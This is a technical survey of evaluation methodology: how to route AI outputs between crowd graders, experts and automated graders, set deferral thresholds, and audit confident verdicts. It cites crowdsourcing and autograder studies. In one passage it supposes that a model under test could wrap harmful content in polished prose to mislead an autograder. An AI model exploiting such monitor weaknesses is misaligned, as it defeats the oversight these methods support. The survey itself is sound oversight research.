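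For one output and a few graders with known error rates, a computer can find the best next grader instantly. This is much harder when 1,000 outputs share a budget, because the best choice for one output then depends on the state of all the others. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, show that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the budget, so they look for a good approximation.

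The simplest case shows why the one-step rule works poorly. Assume that graders are interchangeable and honest, and that the correct label for an output is the one most of them would give. Before any labels arrive, every possible split between graders who would flag an output and graders who would pass it is equally likely. Graders have flagged output A twice, flagged output B once and passed it once, and flagged output C once. The evaluator can collect one more label and wants to judge as many outputs correctly as possible.

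For output C, there is a 75 per cent chance that "unsafe" is the majority view. Another flag, which has a probability of 2/3, would raise that to 87.5 per cent, and a pass would lower it to 50 per cent. The expected change is 2/3 × 0.125 − 1/3 × 0.25 = 0. The expected change for output A is also zero. When one verdict is already ahead, a single label can at most produce a tie. Another label therefore has a positive expected gain only for output B, which is tied, and that gain is 3/16.

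Chen and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. An evaluator who follows the one-step rule and breaks ties by taking the first output on the list buys one label for each output that starts level. She then spends the rest of her budget on the first output, however large the budget is. Breaking ties at random avoids this, but then she often does little more than choose outputs at random.

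Their alternative is the optimistic knowledge gradient, a variant of the one-step rule, which is usually called the knowledge gradient. It scores each output by the better of the two possible results, ignoring how likely that result is. Outputs A, B and C score 1/16, 3/16 and 1/8, so B still comes first, but the others now have positive scores. Scores shrink as labels accumulate, so the rule eventually chooses every output. With interchangeable graders, accuracy (agreement with what most graders would say) approaches 100 per cent as the budget grows without limit. This guarantee is weak, since sharing labels out equally would achieve the same in the long run, so the case for the method rests on how it performs with small budgets.

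In simulations with 21 outputs and a small budget, the optimistic rule assigned labels mainly to moderately difficult outputs and few to those that divided graders most evenly. As the budget rose to 50 labels per output, the output that divided graders most evenly received the most labels. This makes sense if the aim is to get as many verdicts right as possible, because the labels needed to settle one output that divides graders almost equally can settle several moderately difficult ones.

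Two features of the method need changing for safety work. It treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it concentrates on outputs with a roughly 50% chance of being unsafe rather than those near the evaluator's own threshold. By default, it also assumes that every division of opinion is equally likely. When Chen and colleagues simulated outputs for which 80% of labels on average went one way, the default version needed at least 16 labels per output to catch up with a version that started from the true distribution. Unsafe outputs are often far rarer than one in five, so an evaluator should start from a realistic failure rate.

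Another approach keeps the full planning problem and approximates its solution. *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2010) presents TurKontrol, a planner for work in which one person produces something, another tries to improve it, and others vote on which version is better. The planner treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequence of choices based on probabilities because the true state is hidden. The hidden state here is the quality of the two latest versions. At each step the planner can request an improvement, request a vote, or submit the result, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility after costs. A vote is worth most when each version is about equally likely to be the better one.

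Grading is a simpler case of the same framework. The hidden state is whether the output is safe, the actions are to ask a particular grader or to stop, and the planner updates its belief p. The equation for L(p) above is the solution to this simpler problem.

It is less clear how far ahead a planner needs to look. Dai and colleagues found that deeper lookahead improved results when budgets were large. In *TURKPF*, Petuchowski and Lease (2014) rebuilt the planner, using random samples to represent its beliefs with less computation, and found no consistent relationship between lookahead depth and final utility. They could not explain the discrepancy, but it may come from the settings, since they could not obtain the original data and used default settings with simulated workers. In the worked example, most of the improvement comes from looking two labels ahead instead of one. An evaluator who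 doesn't want to build a planner could get much of the benefit by estimating the expected utility of pairs of labels as well as single ones.

A planner can also choose which question to ask. Kang and Tay (2017), in *Sequential Multi-Class Labeling in Crowdsourcing*, study tasks with many possible answers, such as identifying which of nine breeds a dog belongs to. Their planner asks a group of workers an easier question, such as whether the dog's ears are drooping, erect or half-erect, and chooses the next question based on the answer. It maximises the probability of a correct final answer minus the cost of the questions. An evaluator sorting outputs into many categories of harm could do the same. An exact solution is impractical because there are too many possible questions, so Kang and Tay adapt a strategy from a guessing game in which the person answering may lie a limited number of times.

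### Learning about graders while using them

The calculations above assume that sⱼ and tⱼ are known. If the evaluator has only rough estimates and always chooses the grader who currently looks best, she can keep overlooking a better one. A good grader who was unlucky on the first few outputs gets no more work, so the low estimates are never corrected. The evaluator therefore has to use some labels to find out who is good, and get the rest from the good graders she has found.

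Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2015) applies it to graders whose skill depends on the topic. For each topic, the method works as follows.

1. Every grader labels a small number of the same outputs. One output per topic was enough to improve results in their experiments.
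2. The evaluator counts how often each grader disagrees with the majority. This count is the grader's loss.
3. She picks the output on which the weighted vote is closest to a tie.
4. She draws a grader at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the grader's loss on that topic and η controls how strongly past results count.
5. She adds the new label to the weighted vote. If the grader disagrees with the result, the grader's loss rises by 1 divided by the probability of having drawn that grader. The division compensates for the fact that some graders are drawn less often. She then returns to step 3.

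With 40 graders, η is about 0.1 by the ninth label on a topic. A grader whose loss is 10 lower than a colleague's is then about 2.7 times as likely to get the next output. The work is spread widely at first, when losses are similar, and later goes mostly to the better graders.

Keeping separate records for each topic is important. IEThresh, an earlier method in the comparison, gives each grader one score for all topics. In simulations where graders were good at some topics and poor at others, it did worse than random assignment.

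Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the method's regret, meaning how many more disagreements it incurs than if the evaluator had known from the start which grader to use for each topic. The limit grows with the square root of the budget, so the average regret per label tends to zero as the budget grows, but the limit is loose at realistic budgets. For one of their simulations, with 40 graders, four topics and 8,375 labels after the initial round, it is about 4,450 extra disagreements, or more than one for every two labels. The method did far better in practice, which the theorem does not explain.

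A more serious weakness for safety work is that a grader's loss measures disagreement with the other graders. When the others share a mistake, the best grader can end up with a bad record, as with Dawid–Skene, and under this method she also gets less work. The evaluator could use outputs with known answers to measure a loss that doesn't depend on the other graders.

### Limits on each grader's workload

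Choosing the best grader for each output separately often sends all the difficult outputs to the same expert. If she can read only 50 outputs a day, the evaluator has to decide which 50 to give her.

Let vᵢⱼ be the net gain from having grader j label output i. As before, xᵢⱼ is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. For one round of grading, the evaluator maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every grader, where rⱼ is the most outputs grader j can take, and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every output. Mathematicians call this an assignment problem, and standard software solves large versions of it exactly.

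Suppose two outputs each have a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the crowd grader and the expert from the worked example each have time to grade one. The loss from a miss is 30 on the first output and 50 on the second.

| Net gain | Crowd grader | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| First output (miss costs 30) | 0.16 | 0.255 |
| Second output (miss costs 50) | −0.05 | 0.155 |

Giving the expert the first output produces the largest single gain, but the crowd grader's label would then add nothing on the second, so the total gain is 0.255. Giving the expert the second output and the crowd grader the first raises the total to 0.315. The expert should grade the output where replacing her with the cheaper grader would lose the most value, which is not always the output where she adds the most.

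The evaluator can reach the same result by adding a surcharge for the expert's time. With a surcharge of 0.12, the crowd grader is the better choice for the first output, and the expert is still the better choice for the second. In a large evaluation, she can adjust each busy grader's surcharge until demand matches the time available, then choose a grader for each output separately. She can also use the surcharge to judge how much another hour of that grader's time would be worth paying for.

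Real workloads complicate the constraints. If some outputs are long transcripts, each grader's limit should be in hours, which makes the exact optimum much harder to find. Each grader also needs to read some outputs that other graders read, so that the evaluator can compare the graders. She may want to lower the limits for tired graders. Because each output gets at most one label per round, she has to update the probabilities and solve the problem again before any output gets a second label.

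### Whether adapting to earlier labels helps

All these methods use earlier labels to decide which label to collect next. As a result, graders may have to wait for each other, and software must keep track of every answer. With a fixed plan, the evaluator decides at the outset who reads what and sends all the work out at once. Whether adapting is worth the trouble depends on the graders and the outputs.

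Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found surprisingly little benefit. In their model, graders arrive one at a time, do a batch of work and never return. A grader has the same probability a of being right on every output. The quality of the whole crowd is

Q = the average of (2a − 1)².

If 30 per cent of graders are always right and the others guess, Q is 0.3. Karger and colleagues use a fixed plan that assigns outputs to graders at random, with equal numbers for each, and weights the answers by estimated reliability. To reduce the error rate to ε, this plan needs a number of labels per output proportional to (1/Q) log(1/ε). They prove that, in the worst case, an adaptive plan can reduce that number by at most a constant factor. Simple majority voting needs a number proportional to 1/Q², so when Q is low the evaluator gains much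 more by weighting the labels than by adapting the assignment.

The constant factor that the theorem allows could be large. With Q at 0.3 and a target error rate of 1 per cent, their formulas guarantee success with about 565 labels per output and rule it out for fixed plans with fewer than 6.5. An adaptive plan could therefore halve an evaluator's costs without contradicting the theorem.

If a workload limit lets each grader read only a few outputs, the evaluator learns little about how reliable each grader is. When Q is 0.1, the number of labels per output that guarantees a given accuracy falls by more than two-thirds as the limit rises from 2 outputs per grader to 11.

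Karger and colleagues themselves show that adapting can help greatly when some graders are perfect and the rest guess. The evaluator divides 10,000 outputs into groups of 100 and gives each group to one grader after another until two of them return identical answers. Two guessers would almost never match on 100 outputs, so she can accept the shared answers as correct. The error rate approaches zero as the number of outputs grows, which no fixed plan can achieve with the same number of labels per output. But the scheme fails without perfect graders, because two people who are each right 95 per cent of the time would return identical answers to 100 questions only about once in 20,000 attempts.

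The model also assumes that all outputs are equally difficult. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) drops that assumption and finds a clear advantage for adapting. Let φ be the share of perfectly careful graders who would flag an output, and define the output's clarity as d = (2φ − 1)². Clarity ranges from 0, when these graders would split evenly, to 1, when they would all agree. A fixed plan is set before anyone knows which outputs are unclear, so it has to give every output as many labels as the least clear one needs. That number is proportional to 1/d_min, where d_min is the lowest clarity in the set. An adaptive plan needs an average number of labels per output proportional to the mean of 1/d.

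Suppose a third of outputs have a clarity, d, of 1, a third 1/4 and a third 1/16. The mean of 1/d is (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7, but for the least clear outputs 1/d is 16, so the fixed plan should need about 16/7, or 2.3, times as many labels as the adaptive one. In a simulation with these proportions, Khetan and Oh needed about 360 labels per output to reach an error rate of 0.2 per cent with a fixed plan and about 180 with an adaptive one. Adapting saves the most when a few outputs are hard and many are easy. For example, if three-quarters of outputs are completely clear and the rest are divided equally between 1/4 and 1/16, the predicted ratio rises to 4.9.

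The method works in rounds. Every output first gets a modest number of labels, and the evaluator settles those with a clear enough weighted vote. The rest go to new graders in later rounds, with at least twice as many labels each time the method moves to a harder group. This keeps most of the convenience of a fixed plan, because graders within a round can work at the same time. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows roughly how difficulty is distributed and, at each stage, the exact average clarity of the remaining outputs. The simulations used an estimate of that average based on the labels.

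The two results are therefore compatible. An evaluator gains by adapting if she can give more work to graders who have proved reliable, or more labels to outputs that have proved difficult. Karger and colleagues' assumptions rule out both, but safety evaluations usually allow them. Many use a small group of identifiable graders, such as the four in NIST's pilot, and outputs vary widely in difficulty, as the split votes on Aroyo and colleagues' chatbot conversations show.

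The size of the saving is much harder to predict. Safety evaluators often collect two or three labels per output, not 180, and with so few they will often mistake a clear output for an unclear one. The theory also defines the correct label as the majority view and counts all mistakes equally. If graders disagree about an output because they hold different values, an adaptive plan will keep collecting labels for it even though more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

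### What the methods have been tested on

The experiments behind these methods used simulations and simple labelling tasks. None of them measured whether a routing rule improved a safety evaluation.

Chen and colleagues used 800 pairs of sentences for which ten workers each had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. When their rule requested a label, they looked it up among the existing ones instead of hiring someone new. When it took workers' reliability into account, the optimistic rule reached 92.05 per cent accuracy with an average of four labels per pair, and it did much better than competing methods at small budgets. Accuracy then fell slightly as the budget rose. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reusing existing labels, since the rule could choose only workers who had already labelled a given pair, and by then few good choices were left.

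Zhang and colleagues used the same sentence pairs, and every method did well because many workers were reliable. Their method had a clearer lead on 204 questions about sports, make-up and cooking, where workers' knowledge varied by topic. In both cases they used an algorithm to predict the labels that workers had never given, and treated these predictions as the workers' answers.

Live tests are rarer. In *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Dai estimated TurKontrol's parameters from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then used the planner to manage new work there. The planner produced significantly better results than a fixed workflow for the same money. This is the strongest evidence that such planning works with real people, but the workers were improving a piece of work in stages, which is quite different from judging whether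 an output is safe. In *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz used a machine vision system's output and predictions about workers to guide hiring decisions for Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify images of galaxies. Karger and colleagues recruited 28 Mechanical Turk workers to compare colours, but every worker answered all 50 questions, so the experiment tested how to combine labels and not whether to adapt the assignment.

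Safety evaluations differ from these tasks in ways that affect the calculation. Sentence pairs and colour comparisons take seconds to label and all cost the same, while an agent transcript can take half an hour. Mistakes on the test tasks were equally bad in both directions, and the researchers had reference answers to score against. In a safety evaluation, failures may be rare, one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other, and there may be no agreed answer.

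An evaluator could first test a routing rule without hiring anyone. Aroyo and colleagues collected enough labels per conversation to replay the rule on real safety judgements, as Chen and colleagues did with sentences. She could hold back half of each conversation's labels as the reference, use the rule to select labels from the other half, and compare the resulting verdicts with those from the same number of labels chosen at random. She could also weight misses and false alarms differently, and check whether the rule still does better than random selection when her estimates of the graders' error rates are wrong.

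## Deciding which outputs go to people and which to an automated grader

An autograder costs so little that an evaluator can have it label every output. She then has to decide which labels to accept and which outputs to give to a person. The usual rule, called deferral, is to accept a label if the autograder's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise give the output to a person.

Confidence is an estimate of how likely the autograder's verdict is to be right. Some autograders return a probability with each verdict. With others, the evaluator can ask for a percentage, or run the autograder many times on the same output and count how often it reaches the same verdict.

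### When deferral helps

Suppose the evaluator defers a share d of the outputs. On those outputs, the autograder would be right with probability a, and people are right with probability h. Compared with using the autograder alone, deferral changes overall accuracy by

d(h − a).

Deferring outputs to people can help even if they are less accurate than the autograder overall, because only their accuracy on the deferred outputs matters. But they have to be more accurate than the autograder on those outputs, and outputs that an autograder gets wrong are often hard for people too. Deferring outputs by confidence is also no better than deferring them at random unless the autograder's confidence is lower where it is more often wrong.

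Calibration is a stricter requirement. It means that about 90 per cent of the verdicts given with 90 per cent confidence are right, and so on for every level. Scores can all be too high and still put outputs in the right order, in which case the evaluator can find a workable threshold by testing. To calculate the threshold from how serious each kind of mistake is, she needs calibrated scores.

That calculation usually gives different thresholds for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. In the earlier example, where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the crowd grader's label is worth its price when the probability that an output is unsafe is between about 0.9 and 17 per cent. If a calibrated autograder gives a 95 per cent probability that an output is safe, the evaluator should therefore ask the crowd grader. If it gives a 75 per cent probability that an output is unsafe, she should accept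 the verdict, because no single label is worth its price. With a 90 per cent threshold for both verdicts, she would accept the first verdict and pay for a label on the second output.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested deferral for spotting false statements in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference.

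The autograder was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining answers that matched that verdict. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, who supplied five or six labels per sentence. They deferred to them on the 280 sentences where the autograder's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

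| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 deferred | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autograder | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| Majority of human graders | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Deferral | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

Deferral raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences, and took roughly 1,500 human labels. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the autograder alone, so the exact value was not critical. An appendix gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7 per cent, lower than the autograder's.

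Jain and colleagues then tested whether graders would do better if they could see some of the autograder's work. They recruited from the same pool as before and divided the participants into ten groups averaging 72 people, spreading those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across them. One group worked unaided, one saw the autograder's search results, and one saw those results plus the quotations it had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", in which the autograder generated arguments both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate.

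On the 280 deferred sentences, unaided graders were right 67.3 per cent of the time. Graders who saw the search results and evidence were right 73.3 per cent of the time, the only statistically significant improvement from any form of help. Accuracy was lowest with debate, at 64.9 per cent, but the difference from unaided graders could be due to chance.

When the autograder was right, showing graders the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Graders who also saw the autograder's reasoning and verdict scored 86 per cent when it was right but only 69.8 per cent overall, which implies that they scored about 45 per cent when it was wrong. They were following the autograder on sentences that the evaluator had deferred to them because the autograder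 was unreliable. Offering to double graders' hourly pay if they were accurate enough did not stop this.

In a further round with evidence, the researchers collected enough labels to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the deferred sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent. People from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may account for some of the improvement over 89.3 per cent. Every form of help also slowed graders down, so a fixed budget would buy fewer labels.

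Practice had clearly helped by a later wave. Individual unaided graders were right on 82.7 per cent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first wave, though some of this gain may have come from less able graders leaving the pool. On the deferred sentences, evidence no longer gave a detectable benefit, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced graders' accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Deferral still worked. The system scored 90.3 per cent when graders were unaided, 90.5 per cent when they saw evidence and 88.9 per cent when they saw everything.

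An evaluator who wants to help graders with deferred outputs should start by showing them evidence without a verdict. She should also keep one group of graders unaided so she can tell when the help stops being useful.

### Setting the threshold

An autograder's confidence can be a poor guide to how often it agrees with people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4-turbo choose between pairs of AI-written answers or summaries. The probabilities it gave its choices differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 20 percentage points on average, and were generally too high. They therefore used human labels to set the confidence threshold for accepting an autograder's judgment.

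1. People label a random sample of outputs, and the autograder labels the same ones.
2. The evaluator starts with a very high threshold and counts how many of the accepted verdicts disagree with people.
3. She computes an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts disagree, the observed rate is 5 per cent, but she can be only 90 per cent sure that the true rate is below 9.1 per cent.
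4. She lowers the threshold in small steps, and stops before the upper limit exceeds the rate she is willing to tolerate.

With 500 labelled examples and a target of 90 per cent agreement, this procedure met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 trials. A version that used GPT-4-turbo and skipped the third step, relying on the observed rate, met it in only 47.5 per cent. But the full procedure is more cautious, and accepted verdicts on just 56 per cent of the examples. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets a similar limit on errors but adds a web search when the autograder's confidence is low, and flags an output for a person only if the search does not resolve the uncertainty. Its experiments do not include the human review.

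A guarantee of overall agreement offers little protection when failures are rare, because an autograder that called every output safe could meet it. The evaluator should therefore apply the procedure separately to "safe" verdicts and set a limit on misses. This takes more labels. To be 90 per cent sure that no more than 1 per cent of the accepted "safe" verdicts are misses, she needs people to check 230 of them and find no misses.

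The evaluator also has to allow for errors in the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these errors distort the measured error rates of an autograder. In the example at the start, 40 of the 1,000 outputs were unsafe, and the human grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, flagged 84. A perfect autograder would flag only 36 of those 84. If the evaluator treated the human grader's labels as the truth, she would put the autograder's sensitivity at 43 per cent.

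She can correct this if she knows the grader's sensitivity s and specificity t, and if the two make their mistakes independently. Let u be the share of all outputs that are unsafe and flagged by the autograder, and v the share that are safe and flagged by it. Then

share that both flag = su + (1 − t)v,

share that only the autograder flags = (1 − s)u + tv.

In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.036 and 0.004. Solving the equations gives u = 0.04 and v = 0, so the autograder flagged every unsafe output and no safe ones.

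The evaluator also needs to test the threshold on each kind of question. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, an autograder that returns probabilities and no text, and passed its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 instead of to people. On 4,850 public test items, Jev was right 55 per cent of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98 per cent of the time when it was 1. But on 200 general replies that the autograders had to check for false statements without any reference text, Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched the human labels only 54 to 56 per cent of the time, although their average confidence was above 90 per cent. Jev's confidence on these replies was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so it would have been no use for choosing which verdicts to pass on.

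Some of those apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. A person rechecked 26 items from another part of the same dataset that both Jev and GPT-6 had supposedly got wrong, and found no support in the evidence for 24 of the labels. Even so, a threshold from one task may not work on another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that autograders differed from human judgement most on safety measures, so a threshold based on general quality ratings could be especially misleading for safety.

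### Routers that learn where people help

The autograder's confidence doesn't show how accurately people would grade an output. If the autograder has a 60 per cent chance of being right and people have a 55 per cent chance, sending the output to people makes the label less reliable. If the autograder's chance is 85 per cent and people's is 99 per cent, sending it to people helps, even though the autograder is much more confident than in the first case. A learned router is a model that uses past labels to predict which outputs people would grade more accurately than the autograder.

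In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a router they built for the online retailer Wayfair, which had to check product photographs against 11 rules. The router sends each photograph to a cheap model, a more expensive reasoning model or a person. It first predicts each model's chance of matching the human labels, and the chance that both will fail. If both are likely to fail, or neither is likely enough to succeed, the photograph goes to a person. Otherwise it goes to the cheap model, unless the expected improvement from the reasoning model justifies the extra cost.

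The system sent 21.7 per cent of 1,405 test photographs to people, and the models were right on 78.0 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 82.8 per cent, counting every photograph sent to a person as correct. A simple rule based on the models' own confidence sent 20.0 per cent to people and was right on 77.5 per cent of the rest. The router therefore chose photographs for people hardly any better than the simple rule did, and its main advantage was that it used less reasoning. Training it took 6,550 labelled photographs, more human labels than many safety evaluations collect in total.

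A router may do better if it has more than a confidence score. *Trace-aware* routing uses the reasoning that an autograder writes before its verdict. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* describes a router that assesses this reasoning step by step and can hand the output to a person before the autograder finishes. This saves computation, but handing over too early wastes people's time on outputs that the autograder would have labelled correctly. To stay within a fixed human budget, the router prioritizes outputs on which it predicts that the autograder and a person will disagree. In tests on AI-generated images, it consistently improved accuracy for a given human budget. For a safety evaluator, whose main expense is people, the saving in computation matters less than whether the reasoning reveals mistakes that the confidence score does not, which it might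 fail to do when the autograder writes a fluent argument for the wrong verdict.

Researchers have also used learned routing for the preference labels that developers use to train models. Each label records which of two outputs is better. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model first labels every pair. The researchers then use those labels to train a reward model to give the preferred output a higher score. Where the reward model strongly contradicts a label, they reverse the label without human review. People check pairs where the contradiction is less extreme, and the researchers retrain the reward model and repeat the process. They matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent as many human labels.

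The method works because the reward model learns the general pattern in the labels, so isolated mistakes stand out. If the language model makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model may learn it as part of the pattern. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check under 0.1 per cent of the data, drawn from the pairs where the reward model and the labels agree most strongly. This check would expose a language model that had badly misunderstood the task, but it could miss a narrower fault. With 10,000 pairs, it would cover at most ten, and it would miss a 5 per cent error rate about 60 per cent of the time.

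### When screening creates more work

The routing rule also determines how much work reaches people, who may not be able to keep up. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this with queues. In the model, AI workers produce outputs, an autograder screens some of them, and people must approve every output before release. If the autograder or a person rejects an output, an AI worker redoes it.

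In one of their examples, the AI workers can produce 100 outputs in a given period, 30 per cent of them faulty. The autograder can screen up to 90. It rejects 10 per cent of the good outputs and accepts 20 per cent of the faulty ones. Each person can review ten outputs. Screening raises the share of good outputs among those that reach people from 70 to 91 per cent. Their formulas give the following numbers of approved outputs.

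| Number of reviewers | No screening | As much screening as possible | Best amount of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 37 | 37 (screen everything) |
| 9 | 63 | 64 | 68 (screen 32%) |
| 10 | 70 | 64 | 70 (screen nothing) |

With four reviewers, people's time is the bottleneck, and screening by the autograder keeps them from spending it on faulty outputs. Ten reviewers could check everything the AI workers produce. Screening then reduces the total, because each good output the autograder rejects takes up AI worker time that could have gone to a new output. In a range between these cases, the best policy is to leave some of the autograder's capacity unused.

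Which outputs the autograder should screen first also depends on whether human reviewers or AI workers are scarcer. Suppose the autograder is strict with one kind of output, accepting few faulty ones but rejecting many good ones, and lenient with another. If reviewers are scarcer, it should first screen the kind it grades strictly, because the outputs it approves are more likely to be good. If AI workers are scarcer, it should first screen the kind it grades leniently, because it sends fewer good outputs back for rework.

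The rework loop applies to material that AI systems write for an evaluation, such as test prompts that people must approve. It does not apply to the outputs that a safety evaluation is measuring, because sending unsafe outputs back for rewriting would erase the failures the evaluator is looking for. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and it maximises the number of approved outputs, not the accuracy of labels. But it is useful more generally because it shows that the right threshold for deferring to people depends on how busy they are. If graders have time to spare, the evaluator can raise the threshold and give them more of the autograder's moderately confident verdicts to check.

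### Checking the confident verdicts

Deferral does not correct mistakes that the autograder makes with high confidence. In the DeepMind study, the autograder was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were among the 1,638 that no person would see. Even if people had graded every deferred sentence correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5 per cent.

Confident mistakes can also cluster in certain kinds of output. Li and colleagues tested Jev on pairs of answers in which one was better. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5 per cent of pairs if the better answer was more elaborately written, and on 7.9 per cent if the worse answer was more elaborately written. A model under test that put harmful content into polished, professional prose might similarly mislead an autograder.

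A second autograder is unlikely to catch many of the mistakes that the first makes with high confidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev's most confident wrong verdicts with those of three inexpensive language models. The language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0 per cent of the time, whereas independent mistakes would have produced about 50 per cent agreement. For another autograder, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5 per cent. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-6, a much stronger model. Jev was wrong on about 50 of the 2,332 items where its confidence was 1, but there were only two items where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. Faulty reference labels may explain some of this agreement.

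The evaluator therefore also needs people to grade a random share of the outputs that the automated grader is confident about. The expected-utility rule for single labels does not justify this. If one in 200 confident "safe" verdicts is a miss, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a crowd label on any one of them is not worth its price. The random check is worthwhile because it provides evidence about all the outputs that nobody reads.

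If about 1 in 200 of the autograder's confident "safe" verdicts is wrong, people would have to check about 600 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. A human grader with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag about 30 of the safe outputs, so a specialist should review every output she flags before the evaluator concludes that the autograder was wrong.

Ordinary graders may be the wrong people for this check. On the confident sentences in the DeepMind study, the human majority was wrong 18 per cent of the time and the autograder 8 per cent, so replacing the autograder's verdicts with the majority's would have lowered accuracy. The trained fact-checkers who supplied the reference labels would have been a better choice, even at a much higher price per label.

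Correcting the few mistakes found in the random sample makes little difference to the total, so the evaluator gains more by looking for what they have in common. If most of them are in one language or one category of harm, she can send all such outputs to people, whatever the autograder's confidence. She should also include the random sample when she retrains a router or resets a threshold. Otherwise, she will have human labels only for outputs on which the autograder was unsure, and won't learn if it has become less reliable on the rest. Random selection also lets her use these labels to estimate the failure rate without bias, if she records each output's chance of selection.

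## Sampling outputs for human review to measure a failure rate

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 230 are unsafe, so its failure rate is 2.3 per cent. An autograder with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 labels them all. It flags 500 outputs, 207 of them unsafe, and passes 9,500, 23 of them unsafe. The evaluator knows only which outputs the autograder flagged, and must estimate the failure rate from a limited number of human labels. Assume for now that the human labels are all correct.

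If people grade only the 500 flagged outputs and find 207 unsafe, the resulting 41 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate across all 10,000 outputs. Dividing the 207 failures by 10,000 gives 2.07 per cent, but this counts every unread output as safe, so the true rate could be higher. The labels alone cannot show how much higher. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a formula for the range of possible failure rates when people review only some of the outputs. Here the range runs from 2.07 per cent, if all the unread outputs are safe, to 97.07 per cent, if none are.

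Grading some passed outputs as well helps only if the evaluator combines the labels correctly. Suppose people grade all 500 flagged outputs and a random 500 of the passed ones. About 208 of the 1,000 will be unsafe, so a simple average would give a failure rate of 20.8 per cent, nine times the true rate.

### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Each passed output had a 1 in 19 chance of selection, so each label from that group should count for 19 outputs. People read every flagged output, so each of those labels counts once. In general, let rᵢ be the chance that output i goes to a person, let zᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let hᵢ be the person's label, with 1 for unsafe. The estimated failure rate for N outputs is

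(1/N) Σᵢ zᵢhᵢ/rᵢ.

In inverse-probability weighting, an output with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten outputs if it is selected and as none if it isn't, so on average it counts once. The estimated failure rate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average, though it may be too high or too low in any one sample. The method works only if every output's chance of selection, rᵢ, is above zero. If the evaluator never sends people the outputs on which the autograder is confident, no weighting can make up for the missing labels.

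In the example, the sample of passed outputs will usually contain between zero and three unsafe ones. Finding one gives an estimated failure rate of 2.26 per cent, and finding two gives 2.45 per cent. The standard error is 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.47 if people graded 1,000 outputs chosen at random from the whole set.

### Combining human and autograder labels

The evaluator can also use the autograder's labels for the outputs that nobody reads. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, estimate the rate as

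(1/N) Σᵢ [gᵢ + zᵢ(hᵢ − gᵢ)/rᵢ],

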